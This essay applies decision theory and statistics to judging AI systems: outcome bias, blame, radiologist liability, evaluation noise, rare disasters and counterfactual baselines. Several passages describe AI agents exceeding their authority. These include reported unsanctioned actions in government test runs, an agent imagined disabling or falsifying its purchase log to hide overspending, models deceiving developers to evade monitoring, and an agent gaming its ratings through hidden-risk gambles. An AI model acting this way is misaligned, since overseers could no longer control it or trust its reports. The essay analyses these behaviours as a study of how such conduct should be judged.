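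Renier and colleagues also describe an experiment by Prahl and Van Swol (2017), in which participants made 14 forecasts about surgical operations with advice from a computer or a person. The advice was good until the sixth forecast, when it was badly wrong. Participants' reliance on the advice then fell, and it fell more if the advice came from the computer. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. The usual explanation is that people expect machines, unlike humans, to be perfect.

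If people expect a computer never to err, it would be logical for them to lose more trust in it than in a human adviser after the same error. A fairly good human adviser can make one error, but a single error disproves the belief that the computer makes none. The mistake lies in that original belief. Someone who knew beforehand that the two advisers were equally reliable would have no reason to treat the same error differently. After a few late deliveries, the manager in the supplier example might replace the purchasing agent with a human buyer who makes worse choices, while insisting that she doesn't blame the agent.

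### Who gets the blame

Several studies suggest that blame for an AI system's failure tends to fall on the people around it. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) is a meta-analysis of several experiments on algorithmic harm. Greater harm raised blame most for the person or organisation using the AI system, and less for the system itself and its developer. Some participants' explanations suggest they spared the machine because they thought it could only do what its programming allowed. These results fit Stuart and Kneer's idea that serious harm leads people to look for a responsible human, but they don't show that people blame the machine less as harm increases.

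Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found a similar shift when a human and an AI system share a task. Their four studies, with 1,801 participants in total, described a two-member bank team that made a damaging mistake in processing loans, without showing which member had caused it. Participants rated the human's responsibility from 0 to 100, and a human paired with an AI system scored 7 to 14 points higher than a human paired with another human. This held even for participants who imagined themselves as the human and so had a motive to blame the AI system.

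Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to perceived autonomy. People think an AI system acts within limits set by others, so they assume the human was free to question or override it. One study also compared serious misconduct, such as falsifying records, with a filing error. The human paired with an AI system scored 65.59 in the serious case and 64.96 in the minor one, so severity made almost no difference to the human's share. However, the two cases differed in what the team did as well as in how much harm followed. The researchers did not register their predictions in advance.

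By contrast, participants in Feier and colleagues' puzzle experiment were more lenient towards people who had relied on a machine, possibly because the two experiments gave the human different roles. In the puzzle experiment, the human handed over the whole task, and the evaluator decided how much money that choice deserved. At the bank, the human was still working on the task and could in principle have caught the error. A company might therefore avoid some blame by delegating a decision completely, while an employee who must check an AI system's work might receive more. This is a guess, because nobody has tested both arrangements together with the same question.

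*Who's to Blame?*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham, found less difference in how people judged humans and machines. In stories about automated driving, medicine and military decisions, participants blamed agents that broke a norm more than agents that followed one, and the gap was similar for humans and machines. When two agents shared responsibility, more blame for one meant less for the other, whichever was the machine. It is reassuring that participants paid attention to conduct, but the experiments did not compare good luck with bad luck.

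People may also judge fairness by whether the result favours them. Esch, Fares and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Decision Making*, studied how universities allocate topics to students. People's perceptions of an allocation depended on whether it was favourable, but not on whether an AI system or a human had made it. Getting a preferred topic, however, gives a student little evidence of how carefully it was chosen.

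The table sets out what each study asked and whether it compared good and bad results.

| Study | Whom participants judged | Main question | Good and bad results compared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ismagilova and Ploner | A person who could use an algorithm | Reward or penalty | Yes; results mattered either way |
| Feier and colleagues | A person who could delegate | Reward or penalty | Yes; success earned much more |
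| Stuart and Kneer | A human, company or robot | Wrongness and blame | Yes; harm seemed to lower blame for the robot |
| Renier and colleagues | A human or algorithm | Acceptance, blame, intended action | No; every case was an error |
| Nyilasy and colleagues | A human in a team | Share of responsibility | No; every case was a mistake |
| Meier and colleagues | A human or machine | Blame | No; conduct varied |
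| Esch and colleagues | An AI system's or human's allocation | Perception, including fairness | Yes; favourable results mattered |

Much of the disagreement in this literature could come from differences in what the studies measured (third column). People may give money out of gratitude for a good result without thinking the choice was wise. Blame requires someone who can answer for what happened, and many people doubt that a robot can. Judgements about trust concern whether to use the system again. None of these is the same as judging how good the decision was. Stuart and Kneer's question about wrongness comes closest, and the result had only a small effect on people's answers.

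The evidence that outcome bias carries over is therefore strongest for judgments of people who use AI systems. When people judge the system itself, a bad result can lower their trust in it but leave blame unchanged or even reduce it. A developer who collected only blame ratings could wrongly conclude that people had allowed for bad luck, when they had moved the blame to somebody else.

### When an AI system shows what the human missed

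An AI system can also affect how people judge a human who disagreed with it. When a radiologist and an AI system read the same scan, a jury can compare the radiologist's reading with the system's recorded answer, whereas in most decisions nobody sees what the alternative would have been.

Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues tested the effect of this in 2025 with 1,334 mock jurors. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* describes the two cases. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in the brain of a stroke patient. In the other, a radiologist missed an abnormality in a patient's chest, which delayed treatment and led to the patient's death. Jurors decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. Some read nothing about AI, and others read that an AI system had either flagged the abnormality or missed it too. Some of them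 also read the system's error rate. The table gives the percentage who sided against the radiologist, from the figures in AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

| Information about the AI system | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| It missed the abnormality too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| It missed it too, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
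| It flagged the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| It flagged it, and 50% of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

In the brain case, the share of participants who sided against the radiologist rose from 56.3% to 72.9% when the AI system flagged the bleed (p = 0.01). The share fell only to 50.0% when the system missed the bleed, and that drop could have been chance.

This increase isn't simply a bias, because the flag is relevant. The system detected the bleed, which makes it harder to argue that nobody could have found it. If the radiologist saw the flag before deciding, dismissing it without a second look could also be careless. But the jurors' task was to compare the radiologist with other radiologists. If the system finds bleeds that most radiologists would miss, its flag is little help in judging whether this one took ordinary care.

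How much weight the flag deserves depends on how often the system raises false alarms. If half of its flags are wrong, a radiologist who overrules one has, on that information alone, an even chance of being right. When jurors knew this, only 48.8% sided against the radiologist in the brain case, about the same as when the story didn't mention AI. The 1% figure, by contrast, gives the system's reading more weight. The system is seldom wrong when it calls a scan clear, so the fact that it also missed this bleed suggests that the bleed was hard to see. Bernstein thinks that without such figures, jurors tend to assume that AI gets everything right, much as people did in the research on algorithm aversion.

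Error rates helped less in the cancer case, where 73.1% of jurors still sided against the radiologist after learning about the false alarms. The researchers suggest that jurors may have seen the two conditions and their consequences differently.

Mock jurors, like real ones, also see a lopsided sample of decisions. When a radiologist correctly overrules an AI's flag, the patient avoids needless worry or delay, and nobody sues. Only disagreements in which the radiologist was wrong can reach a court. Jurors who see a correct flag and a harmed patient may find it hard to remember how many similar flags were wrong. Like Baron and Hershey's students who learned what a refused gamble would have paid, these jurors know something about the option not taken, though for them that knowledge is partly relevant.

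How the radiologist uses the AI system can also change the verdict. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes a 2026 experiment in which Bernstein and colleagues gave 282 people another stroke case. The radiologist again reports no bleeding although the AI system has flagged the scan. The patient then receives t-PA, a drug that can worsen a brain bleed, and suffers irreversible damage. In one version, the radiologist reads the scan once, knowing about the flag. In the other, the radiologist reads it without the AI system, then again with its feedback, and finds no bleeding either time.

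After the single read, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) after the double read. The scan, the flag, the final report and the injury were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from how participants judged the procedure.

AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that jurors may reward a deliberate process and see a single read as passive deference to the AI. The claim about deference seems unlikely, because the radiologist who read the scan once had disagreed with the AI. It seems more likely that an independent first reading made the disagreement look considered. Rewarding that makes sense if double reading catches more bleeds in general, but if it only makes the same reading take longer, jurors were rewarding the appearance of care.

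The two experiments show that after the same bad result, people's verdicts vary with facts about the odds and the procedure. Neither experiment included a patient who came to no harm, so they don't measure outcome bias. To make verdicts fairer, a hospital could record the odds and the procedure, and so could the company with the purchasing agent.

### Failures that did no harm

Sometimes an AI system does something it shouldn't and nothing bad follows. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, reported unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Judging the severity of such actions by the damage they cause treats a run in which an agent harmlessly exceeds its authority the same as one in which it stays within its limits. The participants in the space-mission experiment made roughly this mistake when they judged a lucky escape about as favourably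 as a smooth mission.

Ten runs in 122 is 8.2%. If the runs were independent and typical of some larger set, the underlying rate would probably be between about 5% and 14%. Suppose each action of this kind had a 1% chance of doing harm in real use. An organisation that counted only harm would expect one case in about 1,220 runs, and could easily complete several hundred runs without learning that it had a problem. If it counted the actions themselves, it would notice the problem within the first few dozen runs.

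Damage still has to count, because people who have been hurt need help and compensation. It is also often easier to establish than a breach of authority, especially when the agent's instructions were vague. Judging conduct alone would group together actions with very different stakes. For example, the purchasing agent would be acting without authorization both if it spent $5 over its limit on a box of screws and if it switched off the log that records its purchases. A sensible rating would be based on the harm each action could be expected to cause, given what was known at the time, and would treat the harm that did occur as evidence about that estimate.

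The incident-reporting rules in the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, rely mostly on harm. The Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The breach of fundamental rights is a partial exception, because an unlawful decision can count before anyone has measured the damage. Otherwise, a near miss in which only luck prevented a death falls outside the definition.

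California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, goes a little further by requiring developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Three involve actual harm: tampering with or theft of a model's weights that results in death or injury, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth depends on the model's conduct and applies even if nobody has been hurt. It covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

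This fourth trigger is narrow. A developer need not report a model that deceives in a test designed to provoke deception. This exclusion is reasonable up to a point, since a duty to report every such result would discourage developers from running hard tests. The trigger also leaves out unsanctioned actions that involve no deception, however reckless. If the purchasing agent openly ignored its spending limit and the parts arrived on time, neither law would require a report. If it falsified its log to hide the overspending, the EU definition would still apply only if one of the four listed consequences followed. California's would apply only if the agent ran on a model the law covers, the deception was aimed at that model's developer and not just at the company using it, and the episode showed an increased risk of catastrophe.

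## How much a result reveals when luck plays a part

Suppose the manager in the supplier example can see only whether the parts arrive on time, not which supplier the agent chose. She thinks the agent is equally likely to be sound and always order from A, or to be careless and always order from B. A late delivery is then evidence about the agent's policy, and she can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much it should change her mind.

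To apply the rule, she multiplies her earlier odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the agent is sound divided by its probability if the agent is careless. For an on-time delivery, the ratio is 0.7 / 0.5 = 1.4. Her odds go from 1:1 to 1.4:1, so the probability that the agent is sound rises from 50% to 58%. For a late delivery, the ratio is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6, and the probability falls from 50% to 37.5%.

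If she replaced every such agent after one late delivery, more than a third of those she replaced would be sound. If earlier work had already made her 90% sure an agent was sound, one late delivery should lower that only to 84%.

Each further delivery multiplies the odds again, if the deliveries are independent. Six on-time deliveries in ten leave the probability at 49%, almost where it started. Seven in ten raise it to 69%, and 28 in 40, the same proportion, raise it to 96%.

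Outcome bias means changing a decision's rating after seeing the result by more than the likelihood ratio justifies. Baron and Hershey's subjects knew both the choice and the odds, so the ratio was 1 and the result gave them no reason to change their ratings.

### How many results it takes

So far the manager has had an easy problem, because she knew that only two policies were possible and how often each succeeds. Suppose instead that she has two agents, knows neither success rate, and wants to find out whether they differ. A common standard is a 5% two-sided test with 80% power. If the agents are equally good, the test wrongly finds a difference one time in 20. If their true rates are 0.7 and 0.5, it detects the difference four times in five. The number of decisions she needs from each agent is roughly

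n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.7 − 0.5)² ≈ 90.

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the two error limits, and the second bracket measures how much luck affects each agent's results. The formula divides by the square of the difference between the agents' rates, so small differences take many decisions to detect. For rates of 0.70 and 0.68, she needs about 8,400 decisions from each agent, which would take more than 30 years at one order per working day.

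Comparisons of AI agents commonly find differences of two or three percentage points, often after a single run of each agent. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much such scores vary when the same set-up is run again. They tested three models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with automatic tests, using two scaffolds (the programs that give a model its tools and manage its steps) and two temperature settings. They ran each of the twelve set-ups ten times. The best and worst scores for the same set-up were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. Scores varied even at temperature 0, which in theory makes a model give the same output every time.

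In several of these set-ups, the standard deviation of the score from run to run reached 1.5 points. With that much variation, two single runs have to differ by more than about 4 points before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. Detecting a real difference of 2 points with 80% power takes about nine runs of each agent. Those runs would show which agent is better at these 500 problems, but not how the two compare on other software work.

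Individual results vary far more than averages. One model in that study, DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of the problems in an average run with one of the scaffolds. In five attempts, it would solve 52.9% of them at least once but only 15.5% every time. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding agent five times. The overall score barely changed (the standard deviation was 0.94 on a 100-point scale), but 16 of the 32 test cases passed in some runs and failed in others. On a single office task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), the same Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another, so a customer who tried it once could have found it either good or bad at the task.

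Luck plays a much larger part in financial markets. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, had six language models trade 56 large American stocks in replays of 2020, 2022 and most of 2026. When two runs of the same model over the same period differed only in their random seed, their results were 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The best and worst models in the 2026 replay were only 8.7 points apart, so one run of each could easily have put them in the wrong order.

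Returns also depend on what the market did. In 2022 an investor who held the S&P 500 lost 18.6%, while each of the six models, on average, lost less than that or made a little. The models had kept more than half their money out of stocks, so their smaller losses are not in themselves evidence of good judgement. They also kept money out of stocks in the rising market of 2026, though less of it, and earned less than the index. Wang therefore estimated each run's alpha, the return left after subtracting what the agent would have earned from its exposure to the market and to broad styles of stock. In 91 runs, no alpha was statistically significant.

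That doesn't prove that the agents had no skill, because a single run could reveal skill only if it were enormous. A run's standard error was typically 7.2 percentage points a year. If the error shrinks with the square root of the time observed, it would take about a century to have an 80% chance of detecting a real advantage of 2 points a year. The average over all the runs is better evidence, and it was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. Wang tested small and mid-size models, so larger ones might do better.

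*When Agents Trade* (2025) concludes from a live test that language-model agents "can indeed trade profitably in real time". Some of its agents did make money. But one agent design lost 38.72% on Tesla shares when it ran on GPT-4.1 and gained 21.91% when it ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, and no model did best across all the assets. With so much variation, one profit is weak evidence that an agent would profit again.

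### Picking the winner

Suppose a company tests 20 careless purchasing agents, each of which makes 10 decisions with a success rate of 0.5. The chance that a given agent scores 8 or more is 56/1,024, or about 5.5%. The chance that at least one of the 20 scores that high is 1 − (1 − 0.055)²⁰, or about two-thirds. The company would probably find an agent with an impressive record, but that agent would still average 5 successes in its next 10 decisions.

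What the manager can infer from a score depends on how it reached her. Suppose she again considers an agent equally likely to be sound or careless, and runs it through one trial of 10 decisions. If it scores 8 or more, the probability that it is sound rises to 87.5%. Now suppose a vendor runs the agent through 20 such trials and shows her only the best. A sound agent would almost certainly score at least 8 in one of them, but a careless one would do so two times in three, so the probability rises only to 60%, about the same as after one on-time delivery.

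Wang compared the agent's decisions in each of 91 runs with 1,000 versions that replaced every stock with a random one from the same sector. Seven runs beat 95% of their random versions, but luck alone would put four or five runs in that group, and six runs did worse than 95% of theirs. An advertisement could still make the agent look skilled by showing only the real trading records from those seven runs.

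A stricter pass mark would help only if the trial were longer. To keep the chance of promoting any of 20 careless agents below 5%, the company would have to require 10 successes out of 10, which a sound agent achieves less than 3% of the time. The company would do better to give the winning agent a new trial and judge it only on that result.

### Rare disasters

Some policies succeed nearly every time and are still bad. For example, a policy that gains $1 with probability 0.99 and loses $200 otherwise loses an average of $1.01 per decision ($0.99 − $2.00). Yet it has about a 60% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of getting through 50 decisions without a loss and making $50. Suppose a manager sees that record and doesn't know whether it came from this policy or from one that earns $1 every time. If she initially thought the two were equally likely, the record should raise her probability for the safe policy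 only from 50% to 62%.

The rule of three estimates the highest disaster rate compatible with a clean record. After n independent decisions without a disaster, that rate is about 3/n at 95% confidence. It is the rate p at which the chance of a clean record is 5%, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so p is about 3/n when p is small. After 50 clean decisions, the rate could still be as high as 6%. The $200 gamble breaks even at a rate of 1 in 201, so the manager would need about 600 clean decisions to rule out a losing policy.

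When the bad outcome is a death, measuring how often it happens takes a great deal of testing. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. The US rates were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. The table gives the test miles needed for each outcome at 95% confidence, and the last row also assumes 80% power.

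| What the test must show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The cars' rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The figure of 275 million miles comes from the rule of three, which here means dividing 3 by the rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving nonstop at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance and about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. If the cars were only 5% safer than human drivers, the test would take 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't establish safety by test driving alone, and recommended adding simulation, targeted tests and pilot studies.

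Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has since come close to the shortest of those distances for deaths, 275 million miles. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026. Those miles include a crash in September 2025, described in Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, in which a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and died after another car struck them. Kalra and Paddock's benchmark counts deaths regardless of who was at fault. If this was the only death, the distance Waymo needs to drive to meet the benchmark rises to about 435 million miles. Clubic reports that the company doesn't yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

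Injury crashes are common enough to measure. Waymo reports 0.71 per million miles up to March 2026, compared with 3.91 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo made that comparison itself, but researchers at an institute funded by American insurers also found a large difference. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes their study of about 50 million miles, in which Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06.

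The cars' lower injury rate would imply fewer deaths too if the ratio of deaths to injuries were the same for software as for people. The ratio might differ, since a car that never gets tired or distracted could avoid most ordinary collisions and still have a rare fault that kills. Waymo's 94% reduction in crashes with serious injury or worse makes such a fault less likely, but can't rule out one that hasn't yet appeared.

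### Many runs and one shock

All these calculations assume that the results are independent. Suppose ten copies of the purchasing agent order from the same supplier in the same week, and the supplier loads all the orders onto one truck, which arrives late. A manager who treated this as ten separate failures would multiply her odds by 0.6 ten times and conclude that the probability of a sound policy had fallen from 50% to 0.6%. But she has seen only one truck arrive late, so the right figure is still 37.5%.

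Usually the results are only partly correlated. If every pair among n results has correlation r, their average is about as informative as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent results. With a correlation of only 0.1, 1,000 copies provide about as much information as 10 independent ones, and adding more copies never raises that number above 10.

A company that runs 1,000 copies of one model gets the same habits in every copy, whereas 20 human buyers would have different habits. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes 3,505 accounts in which agents traded their users' money. All the agents ran the model Qwen3-235B and traded the same 12 crypto tokens over the same 21 days. The users gave them different instructions, which made the accounts less alike, but a general rise in those tokens would still have made thousands of agents look skilful at once. The study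 makes no claims about performance and finds no sign that the agents could predict prices.

Runs of the same model in the same period aren't independent, so Wang's calculation of average alpha treated the 91 runs as 18 combinations of model and period. Even those 18 share just three periods of market history. More runs in the same years would show more about how much the models' choices vary, but very little about how the models would perform in another kind of market.

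Repeated attempts at one task are also correlated, because a model does well on some tasks and badly on others. This affects a widely cited measure of AI progress, the length of task a model can complete half the time. The research organisation METR estimates this for new systems on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measuring a task's length by the time a human expert would need. METR gives each model over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and runs each task six times. It then fits a curve of success against task length and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

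GPT-5's horizon on this measure was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, the correlation between two attempts at the same task was about 0.67. Six attempts at the same task then gave about as much information as 1.4 independent attempts, so testing new tasks would have added much more than repeating the same ones.

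The scarcity of long tasks matters most when measuring the strongest models. METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. To find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks both shorter and longer than that length. Its suite has very few that take an expert longer than 16 hours, so a handful of successes or failures on those can move the estimate a long way. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The estimate is good evidence that the model can do long tasks, but it is too uncertain to tell whether the horizon is closer to one working day or to a week.

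A company that wants to rely on an agent may care more about the length of task the agent can complete 99% of the time. METR doesn't report this because measuring it would take many more tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the answer. By the rule of three, an agent would have to complete about 300 independent tasks without a failure to establish a failure rate below 1%. If one task in 100 were impossible because of a design mistake, no agent could show that it was 99% reliable.

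### When the agent knows more than its judge

An AI system's results can be a clue to information that its judge lacks. A judge who understands less about a decision should therefore sometimes give more weight to its result, depending on what she doesn't understand.

Suppose an agent opens a safe with a six-digit combination on its first try. Beforehand, the manager thought there was one chance in 1,000 that the agent had found the combination somewhere in the company's files. A guess would work one time in a million. The success makes the odds that the agent knew the combination a million times higher, so she can be 99.9% sure that it did. She doesn't need to know how it found the combination, because a guess would so rarely succeed.

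Deliveries are harder to interpret. The table shows how one delivery should change the views of three managers who know different amounts. Two of them start out thinking the agent is equally likely to be sound or careless. The third does not, because that manager can already see what the agent knew and did.

| What the manager knows | Probability of "sound" after an on-time delivery | After a late delivery |
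|---|---|---|
| The agent's information, its choice and the odds | No change | No change |
| The odds for each supplier, but not the agent's choice | 58% | 37.5% |
| Neither the choice nor whether the suppliers differed that week | 54% | 44% |

The manager in the last row thinks there is an even chance that both suppliers had the same on-time rate that week, 0.6. She therefore expects a sound agent to succeed with probability 0.65 and a careless one with probability 0.55. She knows less than the manager in the row above, yet the result should affect her view less. She can learn something from the result because she doesn't know what the agent did, but because she doesn't know the odds either, she can't tell how much the result depended on the agent.

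Collecting more results doesn't always show whether an agent is sound or careless. Suppose a sound agent gets 60% of difficult orders and 80% of easy ones delivered on time, while a careless agent gets 40% and 60%. If an agent gets 600 orders out of 1,000 delivered on time, it could be a sound agent with difficult orders or a careless one with easy orders. Another 10,000 deliveries at the same rate would leave the manager just as unsure. She needs to know how difficult the orders were, or how another buyer would have done with them.

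A manager may be unable to follow a very capable system's plan, in which case she probably can't estimate its chances of success either. A plan that works three times in ten may be excellent if every alternative works one time in ten, but it will usually fail, and a manager who assumes that good plans usually succeed will rate it poorly. Companies may make this worse by giving their hardest work to their best system, whose success rate could then fall below that of a weaker one.

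Baron and Hershey's suggestion that results are especially useful against deceptive decision-makers has a similar limit. An agent that understands the odds better than its judge can choose which risks to take. To get a good rating, it can take the $1 gamble with the hidden $200 loss 50 times and have a 60% chance of a perfect record. Training on many results averages out ordinary luck, but it can't correct for a disaster that never occurred in the sample. The manager can reduce the danger without knowing the odds by limiting how much the agent can lose. If the most it could lose were $50, the same gamble would gain 49 cents on average.

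## What would have happened otherwise

With enough deliveries, the manager can learn how often each supplier is late, but not whether supplier B would have been on time with the particular order that A delivered late.

Statisticians describe this problem in terms of potential outcomes, the results a case would have under each option. Every order has two, one if it goes to A and one if it goes to B. The effect of choosing A for that order is the difference between them, which the manager can't calculate because she sees only one. In 1986 the statistician Paul Holland called this the "fundamental problem of causal inference".

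Developers build decision-support tools from data with the same gap. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Ground(less) Truth* that these data contain the outcome of the action someone chose, but not of the action they rejected. Nobody can look up when a truck that B never sent would have arrived, though the outcome of a rejected action is sometimes available. An investor, for example, can look up the price of a share she decided not to buy, as long as her order would have been too small to move it.

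### What the success rates leave open

Suppose the manager knows both success rates exactly, 0.7 for A and 0.5 for B. Take 100 typical orders, and let x be the number that B would deliver on time but A would not. A would be late with 30 orders, so x is at most 30, and the other 30 − x would be late with either supplier. B would deliver 50 on time, including those x, so 50 − x would be on time with either supplier. A would deliver 70 on time, which leaves 70 − (50 − x) = 20 + x that only A would deliver on time.

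Any x from 0 to 30 fits the two rates. The table shows both extremes and the case in which the suppliers' delays are independent.

| Per 100 orders | B never succeeds where A fails (x = 0) | Independent delays (x = 15) | B always succeeds where A fails (x = 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on time | 50 | 35 | 20 |
| Only A on time | 20 | 35 | 50 |
| Only B on time | 0 | 15 | 30 |
| Both late | 30 | 15 | 0 |
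| Chance that B would have delivered, if A was late | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Chance that B would have been late, if A delivered | 0.29 | 0.5 | 0.71 |

After a late delivery from A, the probability that B would have delivered on time is x/30, which can be anything from 0 to 1. After an on-time delivery from A, the probability that B would have been late is (20 + x)/70, which lies between 0.29 and 0.71. She knows a little more in this case because A has the better record, so there must be at least 20 orders in 100 that only A would deliver on time.

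To get a single figure, she has to assume how the two suppliers' delays are related. Independence gives 0.5 and is plausible if each supplier's delays come from its own machines and drivers. Monotonicity, another common assumption, gives 0. Here it means that B never succeeds where A fails, which would make sense if both suppliers used the same road and only a closed road ever delayed A, while B also had an unreliable truck. Both assumptions fit the rates perfectly, so she would have to defend her choice with other knowledge about the suppliers.

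A randomised trial couldn't distinguish between the three columns of the table, because all three predict the same results. If the company assigned 20,000 orders to A or B by coin toss, it would learn each option's success rate to within about a percentage point. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, make the general point that a trial identifies how patients do under each treatment separately, but not how the same patient would do under both. Researchers then use limits like those above, known as Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. A larger trial estimates these limits more precisely but doesn't bring them closer together.

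The trial does establish the average effect. Choosing A over B gains 20 + x orders and loses x, so the net gain is 20 in 100 whatever x is. That is enough to choose a policy, and most methods for working out what the alternatives would have produced estimate this average.

The manager can sometimes narrow the range for individual orders by learning more about them. According to Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, trial data narrow it to a single value only when at least one option's result is certain. Suppose A is always late in a storm and never late otherwise. Then every late order from A was placed in a storm. If B delivered 40% of its storm orders on time in the trial, the probability that it would have delivered one of A's late orders on time is 0.4.

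Records of choices the agent made freely can also help, as Jin Tian and Judea Pearl showed in 2000. Suppose that when the agent chose the supplier itself, 90 orders in 100 arrived on time, because it had read messages about which supplier was in trouble. Then for at least 90 orders in 100, at least one supplier would have delivered on time. A would have done so for only 70, so B would have done so for at least 20 of the 30 that A would miss. If the trial sends an order to A and it arrives late, the probability that B would have delivered it on time is therefore at least two-thirds. This works only if the orders inside and outside the trial are alike. It also doesn't apply when the agent itself picked A and the order was late, since the agent may have had good reason to think B would be even later.

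### The choice of baseline

Even a manager who knew every potential outcome would have to decide which alternative to compare the agent with. The agent always orders from A and gets 70 in 100 orders delivered on time. Suppose that the company alternated between the two suppliers before it bought the agent, and that an experienced buyer, given the same orders, would phone both suppliers first and get 75 in 100 delivered on time.

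| Baseline | On time per 100 orders | The agent by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Order nothing | 0 | 70 better |
| Usual practice (alternate suppliers) | 60 | 10 better |
| Best choice from the delivery records alone (A) | 70 | Equal |
| Human buyer | 75 | 5 worse |
| Best choice in hindsight | 75 to 100 | 5 to 30 worse |

The last row is a range because it depends on x. Someone who always knew which supplier would deliver could get 70 + x orders on time, and the buyer's record shows that x is at least 5. That result is a poor standard for judging the agent, since nobody has this knowledge when ordering. An agent can match the best choice in hindsight but can't beat it, so even an excellent agent will usually look worse than this baseline.

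Doing nothing is a weak standard for the opposite reason. Almost any purchasing agent is better than none, so a vendor shows very little by comparing its product with having no agent at all.

The right baseline depends on the purpose of the comparison. A company deciding whether to keep the agent should compare it with whatever it would use instead. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, apply this idea to public institutions under the name "bureaucratic counterfactual", a term they take from Johnson and Zhang. For software that predicts whether defendants will return to court, the alternative is judges using their own discretion, with whatever biases they have. Comparing results with the past instead can mislead, because other things may have changed too. Pretrial detention fell in New Jersey after the state adopted algorithmic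 risk assessment in 2017, but Liu and colleagues warn that it is hard to separate the effects of such tools from those of wider reforms to prosecution.

People affected by a decision may reasonably prefer another baseline. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a patient who dies after an AI system overlooks an operable brain tumour. The system is more accurate than doctors overall, but a doctor would probably have found this tumour. The family compares the death with what would have happened if a doctor had made the diagnosis. The hospital answers that using the system was the best policy, and that the death can fairly be compared only with outcomes possible under that policy.

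Both can be right about the facts. Suppose the system misses 5 tumours in 100 and doctors miss 10. As with the suppliers, doctors might have found anywhere from none to all five of the tumours the system misses. The hospital would save lives overall by using the system even if all five families had a justified complaint. Whether it owes them anything depends on what a patient is entitled to expect, which can't be worked out from accuracy figures.

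### When a warning works

Counterfactuals are hardest to establish when an action prevents a disaster. Suppose an AI system monitors a factory's machines and warns when a bearing is likely to fail. Each year it flags 100 bearings, and engineers replace all of them at $1,000 each. A breakdown would cost $20,000.

If 40 of the flagged bearings would have failed, the warnings save $800,000 in breakdowns for $100,000 in replacements. If only two would have failed, they save $40,000 for the same price, and the factory would be better off without the warnings. In both cases, the accounts show 100 replacements, a $100,000 bill and no breakdowns among the flagged bearings.

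The accounts also include every breakdown the system failed to predict, so the manager can see what it costs and what it misses, but not what it prevents. If she cancels it because she sees no benefit, she may learn how useful it was when breakdowns increase. But she can't credit the system for every year with few breakdowns, because the vendor of a useless system could use the same evidence to claim it had prevented 100.

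Some warnings can still be checked after people act on them. A flood warning doesn't stop the river from rising, so people who evacuate can come back and see whether their houses flooded. Evidence is lost only when the response removes the danger itself, as replacing a bearing does, and even then some may survive. Engineers can cut open the old bearing and look for cracks, though a cracked bearing might have lasted another year.

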